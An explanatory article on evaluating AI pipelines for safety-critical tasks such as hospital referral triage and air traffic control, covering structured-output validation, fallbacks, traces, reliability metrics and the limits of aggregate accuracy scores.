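# Evaluating the reliability of AI pipelines without an overall accuracy score

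## What an AI pipeline is and where it can fail

An AI pipeline is a chain of processing stages, some of them AI models and some ordinary software, in which later stages use the output of earlier ones. The AI models are usually large language models, which take text as input and return text. Companies and public bodies use pipelines to sort documents, extract facts from records and propose decisions. Evaluators usually judge a pipeline by its aggregate accuracy, the share of test cases it answers correctly. Some instead examine how the pipeline behaves when one of its parts goes wrong.

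They do this mostly for safety-critical settings. Knight's *Safety Critical Systems* (2002) gives the customary definition, which is that a system is safety-critical if its failure could cause deaths, large financial losses or serious harm to the environment. Aircraft controls are an obvious example, but software that only moves information can also qualify. On October 26, 1992, the London ambulance service switched its whole area from manual to computer-aided dispatch at once. The new system worked at first but almost stopped working as demand rose during the day, and Knight sees good reason to think that people died or were harmed because ambulances arrived late. NASA's *SWE-205*, a handbook entry on identifying safety-critical software, covers such cases with a question about whether the software processes or displays data that people use to make safety-critical decisions.

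Software that reads medical letters would meet that test. In *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges*, Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) give triage (sorting patients by urgency) from hospital referral letters as an example of a safety-critical text task. Britain's National Health Service also plans to give every user of its app an AI triage tool by April 2028, according to HTN's *NHS App AI triage tool pilot highlights benefits* (2026). The tool asks patients about their symptoms and writes a summary for clinicians.

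### Turning a model's text into something software can use

A language model writes its reply a small piece at a time, and each piece is a likely continuation of the text so far. The same request can produce a different reply the next time. Asked how urgent a referral is, a model might reply "I would not treat this as routine, given the trouble swallowing". Any nurse would know what to do, but a program that sorts referral letters by searching the reply for the word "routine" would put this one in the wrong queue. The program needs the answer in a known place, under a known name and in one of a few agreed spellings.

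JSON, short for JavaScript Object Notation, is the most common format for this. The internet standard by Bray (2017), in *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format*, fixes its grammar. Curly brackets enclose pairs of a name and a value, a colon stands between the name and its value, a comma separates one pair from the next, and text goes in quotation marks. A model's answer about one referral letter could look like this:

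```json
{
  "urgency": "urgent",
  "passage": "For the past five weeks food has been sticking when he swallows",
  "confidence": 0.85
}
```

A parser is the program that turns such text into values that other software can work with. Here is the same output with one character missing:

```text
{
  "urgency": "urgent"
  "passage": "For the past five weeks food has been sticking when he swallows",
  "confidence": 0.85
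}
```

The comma after "urgent" is missing. Most people would not notice, but a strict parser stops there and returns an error, so the pipeline has no urgency level for this letter even though the word is in the text. A more lenient parser might accept it, since Bray's standard requires parsers to accept all correct JSON and allows them to accept other forms.

Output that parses may still be unusable, because JSON's grammar doesn't require a field called "urgency". A schema can require one. It is a machine-readable statement of the fields an output must contain and the values each may take. For the sample above, the schema would require exactly three fields: an urgency that is either "urgent" or "routine", a passage of text, and a confidence between 0 and 1. A program called a validator compares the output with the schema and accepts or rejects it. *JSON Schema*, a draft standard by Dusseault,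 Wright and Andrews (2026), proposes rules under which the result may depend only on the schema and the output. The validator therefore doesn't check the output against the letter, and it would also have accepted the output if the model had written "routine" in the first field.

The large providers can now make a model's output follow a schema by allowing, at each step, only text that the schema permits. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* lists the main exceptions: the model may refuse the request, or the reply may hit its length limit and break off. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* adds that the content can still contain mistakes, and that a model may make up values when the input is unrelated to the schema. Pipelines that run small models without this constraint produce malformed output more often. In preliminary tests for *LLM StructCore* (2026), a small model (4 billion parameters) had to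 fill 134 fields directly and produced invalid JSON in more than 30% of cases.

To find out whether "urgent" was the right answer, an evaluator needs to compare it with the ground truth, the answer that evaluators take as correct. In triage it usually comes from clinicians, who can be mistaken and can disagree with each other. Sometimes there is no ground truth. Knight describes the tests of the software meant to shut down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain if something went wrong. The software passed 48% of the test cases and was said to have failed the rest, but for many of those the testers could not determine whether it had passed.

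### An invented example: 1,000 referral letters

This example pipeline and its numbers are invented. A hospital receives referral letters from family doctors. Three language models each read every letter and return an urgency level, the passage that supports it and a confidence, in the format of the sample above. Software then checks the format of the three outputs and repairs what it can. If all three are usable, it takes the level that at least two of the models gave. If any output remains unusable, it sends the letter to a triage nurse, who reads it without help from the models. This is the pipeline's fallback, meaning what it does when it has no usable answer. The software stores a record in every case.

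Real systems have much the same parts. *CausalOdyssey* (2026), a pipeline for rare diseases, salvages malformed JSON and gives each model a field to mark that it abstains. It also checks the claims in its written explanation against a stored record, and substitutes a placeholder ranking if the call to the diagnosing model fails.

Suppose the hospital tries its pipeline on 1,000 letters. A panel of consultants has read them all and judged 50 of them urgent, and the panel's verdicts serve as ground truth. The counts below go by letter, treating the three models' answers to a letter as one output:

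- 920 outputs parse and match the schema at once.
- 60 more do so after repair.
- 20 remain unusable and reach the fallback.

The format counts don't show how many of the 50 urgent letters are in the fallback, which could be any number from 0 to 20.

One of the 50 urgent letters reads, in part: "He has had heartburn for many years, well controlled with tablets. For the past five weeks food has been sticking when he swallows, and he has lost 6 kg." The panel called it urgent because trouble swallowing together with weight loss can be a sign of cancer.

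**Arrival.** The hospital scans the letter and converts it to text. If the scanner misses a page, or the letter is longer than the model can take in, the later stages will process an incomplete letter even if each one works correctly. Vinay (2025), in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, classifies such input failures separately from failures in the model's reasoning and in the surrounding software, and notes that no error signal appears when text is lost this way.

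**Reading.** Model A returns the intact sample shown earlier. Model B returns the version without the comma. Model C returns valid JSON with the wrong answer, "routine", and gives the sentence about heartburn as its supporting passage and a confidence of 0.9. That score doesn't make its answer more credible than Model A's, at 0.85, because a model generates its confidence in the same way as the rest of its text. Vinay warns that later stages and human readers tend to treat a confident tone as certainty. A model may also quote a sentence that isn't in the letter, but software can catch this by searching the letter for it. Clegg and colleagues point out that errors of the same type can differ in severity with their context. Marking a routine letter urgent uses up an early appointment, while marking this letter routine could mean months of delay for a man with cancer.

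**Format check.** The outputs of Models A and C pass, and Model B's fails. The model is at fault here, but the checking software can also be at fault. Models often wrap their JSON in code fences, the marks that programmers put around a block of code. The software behind *MDIA* (2026), a medical pipeline, could not parse fenced JSON and sent the affected decisions to a fallback route without any alert, until the developers added a step that strips the fences.

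**Repair.** The software inserts the missing comma and parses Model B's output again. This time it passes, so the letter belongs to the group of 60. Other repairs are riskier. If Model B's reply had broken off just before the urgency level, a rule that fills empty fields with "routine" would have produced valid JSON containing an answer that no model gave. Asking the model again might produce a different answer. Passing on malformed output without repairing it can be worse still. In *Two Calls Beat Five Agents* (2026), a model with 7 billion parameters produced malformed JSON 30–40% of the time, and the software passed it as plain text to the next model, which had to work from fragments of JSON and reasoning without the original question.

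**Reconciliation.** Model A's answer is "urgent" and Model C's is "routine", so Model B's repaired answer decides the vote and the letter goes into the urgent queue. A doctor who sees only the final level cannot tell that the vote was split two to one. Voting also does not protect against a common-cause error, one that several models make on the same case for the same reason. If all three had based their answers on the long history of heartburn, which comes first in the letter, the vote would have been unanimously "routine".

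**Fallback.** If the repair had failed, the letter would have gone to the nurse. That is safe as long as somebody is working through the nurse's queue, but over a long weekend the letter might go unread. Many programs use a default answer instead. By default, the code for *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), a study of cooperation among AI agents, tries up to ten times to get a usable reply. It can then enter the choice "GREEN", with an error message in place of the model's reasoning. The main model in that study never triggered the default answer. In a hospital, a default of "routine" with no such message would be a silent fallback, because the record would show it as an ordinary answer. In the scoring instructions for *TeleMedBench* (2026), a test of AI doctors in online consultations, the default is the middle of three urgency levels, used when the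 scorer cannot tell how urgently the AI doctor recommended that the patient be seen. The scorer must also flag any level inferred from a quotation.

Engineers call the stored **record** of one run a trace. A full trace holds the inputs, the intermediate outputs, any tool calls (requests from a model to another program) and the final result. For this letter, it should contain the text as the models received it, the three replies as they arrived, the inserted comma and the vote of two to one. If the software stores only the word "urgent", nobody can find out afterwards that the decision depended on a repaired output. Intermediate outputs also help locate errors. In the *LLM StructCore* pipeline, a model first condenses the source text and fixed rules then turn the summary into fields, so the developers could see that more than 85% of errors arose because the model left out a fact. Even a good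 trace may be slow to use. Clegg and colleagues built a demonstration that linked every claim to a verbatim extract from the patient's record, and found the extracts hard to match with the claims because the records' text was sometimes complex.

With the panel's verdicts in hand, an evaluator can count how many of the 50 urgent letters the pipeline missed. In daily use no panel reads every letter, but an evaluator can still put five questions to the pipeline:

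1. Can software parse the output and match it to the schema, as it could at once for 920 of the letters?
2. When an output is malformed, can the pipeline repair it without changing the model's answer?
3. What happens to the 20 letters for which there is no usable answer, and does the record show it?
4. When the models disagree, or one model gives different answers on repeated runs, does the final decision stay the same, or does the pipeline flag the conflict?
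5. Can someone outside the hospital reconstruct from the trace how a letter got its urgency level?

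## Why some evaluations leave out the accuracy score

None of those five questions concerns how many letters the pipeline gets right. Evaluators can justify leaving that number out with a simple calculation. Suppose the hospital replaces its three models with a program that labels every letter "routine" without reading it. The panel judged 950 of the 1,000 letters routine and 50 urgent, so the program is 95% accurate but misses every urgent letter. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine*, a guide for clinicians and researchers, explains that when a condition is rare, a model can reach high accuracy by giving every patient the more common answer and still have no clinical value.

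A program that reads the letters can have a lower accuracy score than one that reads nothing. Suppose it finds 45 of the 50 urgent letters but also marks 60 routine ones urgent. That makes 65 errors and an accuracy of 93.5%, so anyone choosing by accuracy would pick the program that reads nothing. Accuracy counts a missed urgent letter and a needless early appointment as one error each. The program that reads is better if a missed urgent letter counts for more than one and a third needless appointments, and a hospital would surely set the ratio far higher than that.

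### What one percentage leaves out

Weighting the two kinds of error would fix this example, but weighting is harder when an error's seriousness depends on where it occurs in the text. In air traffic control, "climb to flight level 350" and "climb to flight level 350 after RIVER" share most of their words, but a pilot who misses the last two will climb too early. *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (Chang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses this example and tests whether models can judge such mistakes. Pilots repeat each instruction back to the controller, so the researchers wrote 1,000 such repetitions, 700 of them with a deliberate error. They asked models whether each repetition was correct and how dangerous any error was. Of the six models tested without extra training or examples, GPT-4o mini was right most often about whether a repetition was correct, at 79%, but it also rated the danger too low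 most often, in 46% of all cases. Qwen-Plus was right 78% of the time and rated the danger too low in only 5% of all cases.

An average also doesn't show where the errors fall. In *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control*, Chang, Guleria and colleagues (2026) had 11 models extract details from 1,000 radio messages on the ground frequencies of Singapore's Changi airport. The leading models often identified callsigns, which show which aircraft a message concerns, with over 94% accuracy. Several models identified fewer than 20% of the runways. Runway names make up 1.4% of the labelled words, so these mistakes would hardly lower an average over all words, but getting a runway wrong can lead an aircraft to enter one without permission.

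Some dangerous cases are so rare that a test set may contain none. Clegg and colleagues describe patients who once received bleomycin, a chemotherapy drug. Their lungs may stay sensitive to oxygen indefinitely, and anaesthetists routinely give patients much more oxygen than room air contains. That oxygen can scar the lungs even years after the chemotherapy, and a large share of the patients in reported cases died. Staff used to put a warning sticker on the front of the paper notes, but in an electronic record the warning is one flag among many. A summary that lists nine of a patient's ten risks but omits the bleomycin could lead to the patient's death even though it is 90% complete. Testing more patients helps only slowly, because it takes a very large number of failure-free cases to show that a grave error is rare.

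Many tasks also have no agreed answer to score against. Two good summaries of the same patient's risks may have few words in common. Developers often score such text by how closely it resembles a reference that a person wrote, but Clegg and colleagues object that resemblance is a poor guide to meaning and does not show what the model left out. The only way they know to find an omission is to check the output against the source by hand. Evaluators also sometimes lack a record of past mistakes to learn from, because qualified staff have so far done these tasks to a high standard.

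Clegg and colleagues conclude that "generic performance benchmarks carry no weight in most safety critical contexts". A model's score in a public medical exam, for example, is little evidence of how well it will handle the hospital's referral letters. Because the objection is to generic benchmarks, it does not apply to a test on 1,000 of the hospital's own letters, read by its own consultants. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) reach a similar view from engineering in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*. They hold that average accuracy on a benchmark measures what a system is capable of, and that a claim that it is reliable also needs a definition of failure, a description of the conditions of use, and evidence from those conditions. That evidence may no longer be valid when somebody changes the model, the prompt or a tool.

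### Scoring agreement instead

Clegg and colleagues propose a different kind of score. Their demonstration is an imaginary clinic in which one AI agent, a language model with instructions for a role, plays the anaesthetist and summarises the risks of an operation. Other agents play specialists, such as a cardiologist, and write summaries of their own. An adjudicator agent then compares the anaesthetist's summary with each specialist's and gives a score out of 100, made up of five parts:

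- coverage, the share of the specialist's risks that the anaesthetist's summary also contains (30%)
- critical items, which come from fixed safety rules (30%)
- correctness and specificity (20%)
- agreement on the order of the risks (10%)
- agreement on what to do about them (10%)

One of the fixed rules is that a potassium level of 6.0 or more must delay surgery. If the anaesthetist's summary misses such a major rule, the adjudicator may award at most 40% of the marks for critical items. An otherwise perfect summary would still score 82 points (30 + 12 + 20 + 10 + 10), which counts as medium agreement. So another rule caps the total at 69, which counts as low agreement, and sends the case to a person for review.

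Clegg and colleagues criticise the score they built. If the anaesthetist agent and the specialist agent both overlook the bleomycin, no cap applies and the score can be high. This is the same kind of common-cause error as when the three models all fix on the heartburn. The adjudicator has instructions to "penalise" inaccuracies, but they don't specify by how much. It may also treat "SpO2" and "arterial oxygen saturation" as different measurements. High marks for a vague quality such as specificity can offset low marks for something that could injure the patient. Clegg and colleagues want ordinary program code to do the arithmetic so that somebody can trace it, and they question whether the vaguer parts belong in the score.

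Some evaluations don't report how often the agents caught or missed a risk, on the grounds that such figures depend on the model. They do, but a hospital installs one particular model and needs the figures for that model. Without them, nobody can tell whether a summary with 90 points is safe.

### Twelve metrics for reliability

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) propose a larger set of measures and test them on real systems. They study agents that act through tools such as web browsers and databases. They take four dimensions of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries and divide them into twelve metrics. Each metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

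| Dimension | Metric | How it works | Needs to know which answers were right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of repeated runs that succeed | Yes |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | Falls as runs differ in how often they use each type of action | No |
| Consistency | Order of actions | Falls as runs differ in the sequence of their actions | No |
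| Consistency | Resources | Falls as cost, time or number of calls varies between runs | Only to pick out successful runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, divided by normal accuracy (at most 1) | Yes |
| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy with altered data formats and tools, divided by normal accuracy (at most 1) | Yes |
| Robustness | Prompt | Accuracy with reworded instructions, divided by normal accuracy (at most 1) | Yes |
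| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and the share of right answers | Yes |
| Predictability | Discrimination | How often a success has a higher stated confidence than a failure | Yes |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome (1 or 0) | Yes |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule | No |
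| Safety | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of the worst breach, over the tasks that have one | No |

Rabanser and colleagues applied the metrics to 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web searches, work with files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, in this case handling refunds and booking changes for an airline. Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail with a probability of 20%.

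Accuracy rose steadily over the period, but overall reliability rose only moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Newer models' stated confidence matches their accuracy more closely on average, but on GAIA it has become no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Agents tend to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. Smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones.

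The scales may explain part of the gap between the two trends. Most models already score close to 1 for coping with tool failures and altered formats, so those metrics have little room to rise. Outcome consistency is low for all the models, so the newer ones had plenty of room to improve, but they mostly did not. The results also come from only two benchmarks, each with one way of connecting the models to their tools.

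The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety because an average can hide rare disasters. Their example is an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%. They treat any decline in safety as a violation of a separate, hard constraint. Yet their combined safety score also averages over tasks. It is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a breach and the average severity of those breaches, which gives 1 − (0.01 × 1.0) = 0.99 for the agent in their example. To notice the catastrophes, a reader has to look at the harm metric on its own, which is 0 for this agent.

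### Whether reliability is independent of accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues describe their twelve metrics as independent of raw accuracy, but seven of them require the evaluator to know which answers were right. Resource consistency does too if it covers only successful runs, as an appendix specifies. Without ground truth, an evaluator could compute only the two metrics for sequences of actions and the two for safety.

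Mistakes in the ground truth carry over into the reliability scores. Other researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so Rabanser and colleagues based their main results on the other 26. Accuracy and predictability, especially calibration, were higher on these 26 tasks than on the full set. On the full set, an agent that was confident and right could look overconfident because the answer key was wrong.

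The claim of independence can mean that a system may be reliable without being accurate, or the reverse. The formulas allow this. For example, outcome consistency is (2p − 1)², where p is the fraction of runs that succeed. With five runs of a task, five successes give 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, because the square of −1 is 1, so a system that is always wrong gets the highest score. In the results, some models were more consistent on GAIA's harder tasks than on its easier ones. Rabanser and colleagues think this is likely because the models failed the harder tasks every time.

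The program that labels every letter "routine" scores very well on these metrics. Its consistency is 1 because it gives the same answer and takes the same steps in every run. Its robustness is also 1 because it does not read the letters, so rewording or reformatting them changes nothing. If it reports 95% confidence for every letter, its calibration is perfect, its Brier score is 0.95, and its overall reliability is 0.98. Of the ten metrics outside safety, only discrimination would reveal the problem, because the program is equally confident in its right and wrong answers, but discrimination does not directly enter the overall score.

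The opposite objection is that reliability metrics are redundant because a capable enough system will be reliable anyway. Rabanser and colleagues answer this well. They accept it for a system that is always right, but point out that current models are far from that. Below that level, equally accurate systems can behave very differently. For example, two pipelines might each misjudge 10% of the letters. If one fails on the same letters every time, the hospital can find out what those letters have in common and send that kind to a nurse. It can't do this for the other if the errors fall on different letters in each run.

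### The case for counting right answers

Accuracy scores let people compare different systems and versions of the same system. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) argues that aggregate scores increasingly obscure how systems behave, but still lists rankings and regression tests (checks that an update has not broken anything) among the purposes of evaluation. If a model loses 20 points on a familiar benchmark after a change to its training data, its developers know that something went wrong, regardless of what the benchmark measures. Accuracy is also related to safety. In the tests by Rabanser and colleagues, the most capable model from each company broke the fewest rules.

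A count of right answers also exposes systems that behave well but are useless. Pan and colleagues want an evaluator to record a success when a system notices that its reasoning lacks support and refers the case to a person. This standard is sensible for a single letter, but a pipeline that referred every letter to the nurse would always meet it and save the nurse no work. Similarly, in the air traffic evaluation, a model that called every repetition extremely dangerous would never rate the danger of an error too low. Llama-3.1-8B was a milder case. It rated the danger too low in only 3% of cases, the best figure of the six models, but gave the right level of danger in only 24%, the worst.

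Doing nothing can also be harmful. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) took 100 cases in which a family doctor or other generalist had asked a specialist for advice, and had AI systems recommend what to do. In the main comparison, the recommendations carried a potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Recommending nothing would have carried that potential in 37% of cases.

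The study by Wu and colleagues also weakens the objection that a task without a single right answer has no ground truth. They compiled 4,249 actions that a doctor might take in the 100 cases, and three doctors rated each one on a nine-point scale from harmful to necessary. For 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate actions, the three ratings lay within a three-point range. An error counted as severe only if all three doctors judged it severe. Because the list included necessary actions, the evaluation could detect omissions, which accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. Doctors still had to review the cases by hand, as Clegg and colleagues would expect, but they did so only once, and a language model then scored the answers. The model agreed with doctors about as well as they agreed with each other, but it often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it.

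Evaluators can also keep an accuracy score but split it into parts or use a stricter definition of a right answer. The all-routine program has an accuracy of 100% on routine letters and 0% on urgent ones, and seeing both figures would be enough to rule it out. In the Changi study, the best model had an accuracy of only 0.42 when a message counted as right only if the type of action and every critical detail were correct.

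### Declining to average and declining to measure

An evaluator who distrusts a single average can report the results separately instead of combining them, or can stop checking whether the answers are right. Most objections to the average support only the first option. For example, some errors are more serious than others, which is a reason to count the serious ones separately, but doing so requires more knowledge of the right answers than computing the average does.

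*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) evaluates the advice that language models give to operators of industrial plants, and it withholds the overall score from any proposed action that fails a check. It judges the diagnosis and the action separately, since a model may correctly identify a cooling failure in a reactor but propose a step it has no authority to take. A model with an incomplete diagnosis may also rightly choose to wait, check or call someone. Each action has to pass five levels of checks, on matters such as the evidence for it, the authority to take it and its physical consequences. An action that fails any of them is also left out of the ranking, so good marks elsewhere cannot make up for the failure. Misra and colleagues have so far built the framework for two types of plant, and they do not offer it as a safety certificate.

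In *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, Chang and colleagues keep a single score but calculate it so that a grave error outweighs many correct details. They asked 40 air traffic controllers to rate how serious it is to miss each kind of information, and turned the ratings into weights. In an ordinary weighted average, an instruction with the wrong altitude still scores 0.68. They use a geometric mean instead, which multiplies factors rather than adding them, so one factor close to zero lowers the whole score. An instruction scores about 10 to the power of −5m, where m is the share of the weight that the model missed. The wrong altitude (m = 0.32) scores 0.02, while a wrong controller's name (m = 0.08) scores 0.39. For GPT-5.4, the strongest of eight models, the average over all messages falls from 0.77 to 0.54.

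The size of that fall depends partly on the choice of a small constant, 0.00001, which keeps the formula from taking the logarithm of zero and produces the 5 in the exponent. With a constant of 0.01, the wrong altitude would score 0.23. Chang and colleagues report that the main rankings stayed stable when they varied the constant, and that their score follows controllers' own ratings of 200 outputs more closely than the ordinary weighted average does (a correlation of 0.68 against 0.59). The conventional score, which treats all details alike, puts the same model first and the same two last. It would have been adequate for choosing a model, but much less useful for deciding whether any of them was good enough to use. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) makes the same distinction in medicine between evaluating a model, for which statistical measures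 are essential, and deciding to use it, which also requires considering the consequences of each kind of mistake.

A lack of ground truth is the only reason to stop measuring correctness, and ground truth is rarely missing entirely. A hospital that cannot have consultants read every letter can have them read a few hundred, with extra letters of the kinds it is most concerned about. Until it does, its evaluators can examine how the pipeline behaves, starting with whether software can read the output. They should not treat good results from these checks as a substitute for measuring correctness. *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (2026) supports this warning with tests of one pipeline.

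## Checking that output can be read and used by software

A program can check much of an output without having the right answer to compare it with. It runs the checks in order because it cannot test a missing field's value, or detect a missing field in text that does not parse. The table lists six levels of checking, each with an output about the man with trouble swallowing that fails at that level and passes the earlier ones. The example for the fifth level assumes that the schema also requires the number of days within which a doctor should see the patient.

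| Level | What the program checks | An output that fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The text parses | `{"urgency": "urgent", "passage": "food has been` |
| 2 | Every required field exists | `{"urgency": "urgent", "confidence": 0.85}` |
| 3 | Types and ranges are right | `{"urgency": "urgent", "passage": "food has been sticking", "confidence": 85}` |
| 4 | No field is empty | `{"urgency": "urgent", "passage": "", "confidence": 0.85}` |
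| 5 | The fields agree with one another | `{"urgency": "urgent", "passage": "food has been sticking", "confidence": 0.85, "days": 120}` |
| 6 | References point to real source text | `{"urgency": "urgent", "passage": "he has vomited blood", "confidence": 0.85}` |

The first output broke off mid-sentence. The third gave the model's confidence as a percentage instead of a value between 0 and 1. An output that passes the first three levels is structurally valid, meaning it parses and satisfies its schema. A schema can also cover the fourth level by setting a minimum text length. The last two levels usually need extra code, such as a rule that "urgent" cannot go with more than 14 days and a search of the letter for the quoted passage. The search should ignore differences in spacing and line breaks, or it will reject genuine quotations from a scanned letter.

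The sixth level is the last check of structure, and any further check would have to assess content. A program can confirm that the letter contains the sentence about heartburn, but not that the sentence is a poor reason for calling the letter routine, so Model C's wrong answer passes every level. The fifth level already comes close to checking content. If "urgent" is paired with 120 days, at least one of the two is wrong, but someone has to read the letter to find out which.

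### Valid JSON with missing contents

An evaluator who checks only that output parses can overlook a system that does not work at all. Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a prototype that turned the logs of industrial work shifts into summaries for the next crew and for a compliance dashboard. A single prompt gave the model the whole log and asked for the whole summary. Every output was valid JSON, but none met the data contract, which specified the sections a summary must contain. Some sections lacked their subfields and others held empty lists. A crew member who saw no events or pending tasks in such a summary might have concluded that the shift had been quiet.

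The developers then checked each field in the schema and found that the log already contained the values for more than half of them, including timestamps and severity levels. Ordinary code now copies those values, and the model only makes judgements, such as which section a log entry belongs in. Each of the model's answers includes the identifier of a log entry, which a program can look up to check the reference. In tests on 15 synthetic logs, the output complied with the contract for 7 logs at first (47%), then 11 (73%), and finally all 15.

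All the failures that remained after the redesign came from shifts in which the operator had logged no system conditions. An empty section could be correct for such a shift, but the check treated it as an omission. The developers changed the code to write an entry stating what it examined and that it found nothing. This is good design because readers can now tell a quiet shift from a fault. It also makes the final 100% weak evidence about the model, since code fills the sections whatever the model returns. The figure does not measure whether the model put each entry in the right section, and Microsoft did not test real logs.

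### The validity rate and its denominator

The validity rate is the number of structurally valid outputs divided by the number of outputs the evaluator requested. The hospital's rate is 92% before repair and 98% after it, so a report needs to state which of the two it gives. It also needs to state what counts as one output. The hospital counts by letter, and each letter has three replies. Since 80 letters failed at first, between 80 and 240 of the 3,000 replies were malformed, so the validity rate per reply before repair was between 92% and 97.3%.

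Measured accuracy also depends on which letters are counted. Suppose the vote gives the right level for 874 of the 920 letters whose outputs passed at once. That is 95% of those letters, but only 87.4% of all 1,000 if the other 80 are treated as errors. If the pipeline had judged all 80 correctly, the figure would be 95.4%, so the missing letters could change the result by eight percentage points. The 95% is also likely to be too high if long and complicated letters produce most of the malformed outputs, because they are probably harder to judge as well.

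Even a few missing answers can reverse a close comparison. *Answer Correction with Verifiable Rewards* (Rickesh, Vinodh and Kamath, 2026) tested a Gemma model with 31 billion parameters on 5,519 questions about driving scenes. The model answered 78.53% correctly when it replied directly and 78.28% when it reasoned first, but 28 answers were missing when it reasoned first. Leaving out those 28 questions raises the score with reasoning to 78.67%, which makes reasoning look slightly better instead of slightly worse. The difference is too small to matter either way.

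When the output is a verdict on safety, an evaluator has to decide how to count a malformed reply, if at all. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) examines how far safety results shift with the setup of the model that judges them. In that study, 4.6% of the judge's verdicts did not parse. The average shift was 11.5 percentage points whether the researchers left these out or counted them as "not harmful", and 13.7 points if they counted them as "harmful". For GPT-4.1 alone, counting them as "harmful" increased the shift from 2.1 to 5.5 points.

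A medical example shows how a good score can hide unusable replies. In *SDS screen-positive prediction from structured questionnaires in university students*, Yang, Cao and colleagues (2026) had three language models predict whether students would reach the cut-off on a depression questionnaire. The models received the students' results on other questionnaires and had to return a JSON object with a label, a probability and the evidence. The researchers tried four prompts with each model on 2,186 students. They derived the yes-or-no prediction from the probability and ignored the model's own label, so a conflict between the two fields could not affect the result.

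One measure was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen student who reached the cut-off received a higher probability than a randomly chosen student who did not. A perfect model scores 1 and guessing gives 0.5. Gemini 3 Flash with prompt B scored 0.818, as high as GPT-5.4 mini with the prompt that ranked first overall. But 140 of Gemini's replies contained no usable probability, which left 93.6% usable. GPT-5.4 mini produced one unusable reply across all four prompts, and Claude Haiku 4.5 produced none. Software converted values such as "85%" to 0.85 before the replies were counted, so these counts don't show how often the raw output was valid JSON.

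The AUROC of 0.818 covers only the usable replies. If all 140 missing students had reached the cut-off and Gemini had ranked them below everyone else, the AUROC for the full group would be about 0.60. This worst case is very unlikely, but it can't be ruled out from the reported score. For yes-or-no predictions, Yang and colleagues counted every unusable reply as an error. Gemini with prompt B came last on their main measure of these predictions, but unusable replies can explain only a small part of that. With prompt A, it had only 27 unusable replies and still came second to last. Its probabilities were also far from the observed rates with both prompts.

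### Constrained decoding

Developers can prevent many structural failures by using constrained decoding. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and software picks one. Constrained decoding first removes every token that would make a valid output impossible, then rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. *ChopChop* (2025) states the rule formally. If ω is the text so far and Φ is the test that the finished output must pass, then ω is acceptable when Φ(ωω′) is true for some continuation ω′. For example, if the urgency field must be "urgent" or "routine", then after `{"urgency": "` the model can only write tokens that begin to spell one of those words.

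Anthropic tells developers that with this method they need no retries for schema violations. But the method can change the answer. Suppose the only valid urgency levels are "routine" and "urgent", and a model that writes letter by letter is equally likely to start with "r" or "u". After "r" it always writes "routine". After "u", without constraints, it writes "unclear" nine times out of ten and "urgent" once. It therefore answers "routine" in 50% of cases, "unclear" in 45% and "urgent" in 5%. With constraints, "u" can only lead to "urgent", so "routine" and "urgent" each occur in 50% of cases, even though the unconstrained model wrote "routine" ten times as often as "urgent". If the model had written "review" instead of "unclear", the constraints would have turned that 45% into "routine".

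*Metamodel-Guided Model Generation with Layered Constraints* (2025) describes this as a general property of removing tokens step by step, which usually changes the relative probabilities of the valid outputs. In the example, removing tokens also turns a visible format failure into an ordinary-looking answer. The validity rate rises to 100%, but the hospital no longer learns that the model was undecided about almost half of such letters. The remedy is to include the doubtful case in the schema, for instance as a third level called "unclear" that sends the letter to the nurse. OpenAI requires the model to fill in every field of the schema, but developers can allow the value "null" for no answer.

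Constrained decoding also doesn't guarantee that the output will end. A model can keep nesting permitted lists or objects until it reaches the length limit. In tests for *Stay Within Your Bounds* (2026), well under 100% of the outputs from existing methods satisfied the schema, and raising the limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens made little difference. The paper's method steers the model towards text that it can still complete. OpenAI warns of a similar fault in its older JSON mode, which enforces valid JSON but no schema. If the prompt doesn't ask for JSON, the model may write blank space until it reaches the limit.

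Output can be grammatical JSON, complete within the length limit, and still not follow the schema. *TruncProof* (2026) presents a method that always produces grammatical JSON within a given length, but with the simplest way of choosing tokens, only 51–62% of its outputs followed the schema.

Providers also enforce only part of what a schema can express. According to Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models*, the feature does not support limits on numbers or text length. A confidence of 85 or an empty passage could therefore pass the schema check, and the hospital would have to check for both afterwards. OpenAI supports limits on numbers, but not for models that a customer has fine-tuned (trained further on its own data).

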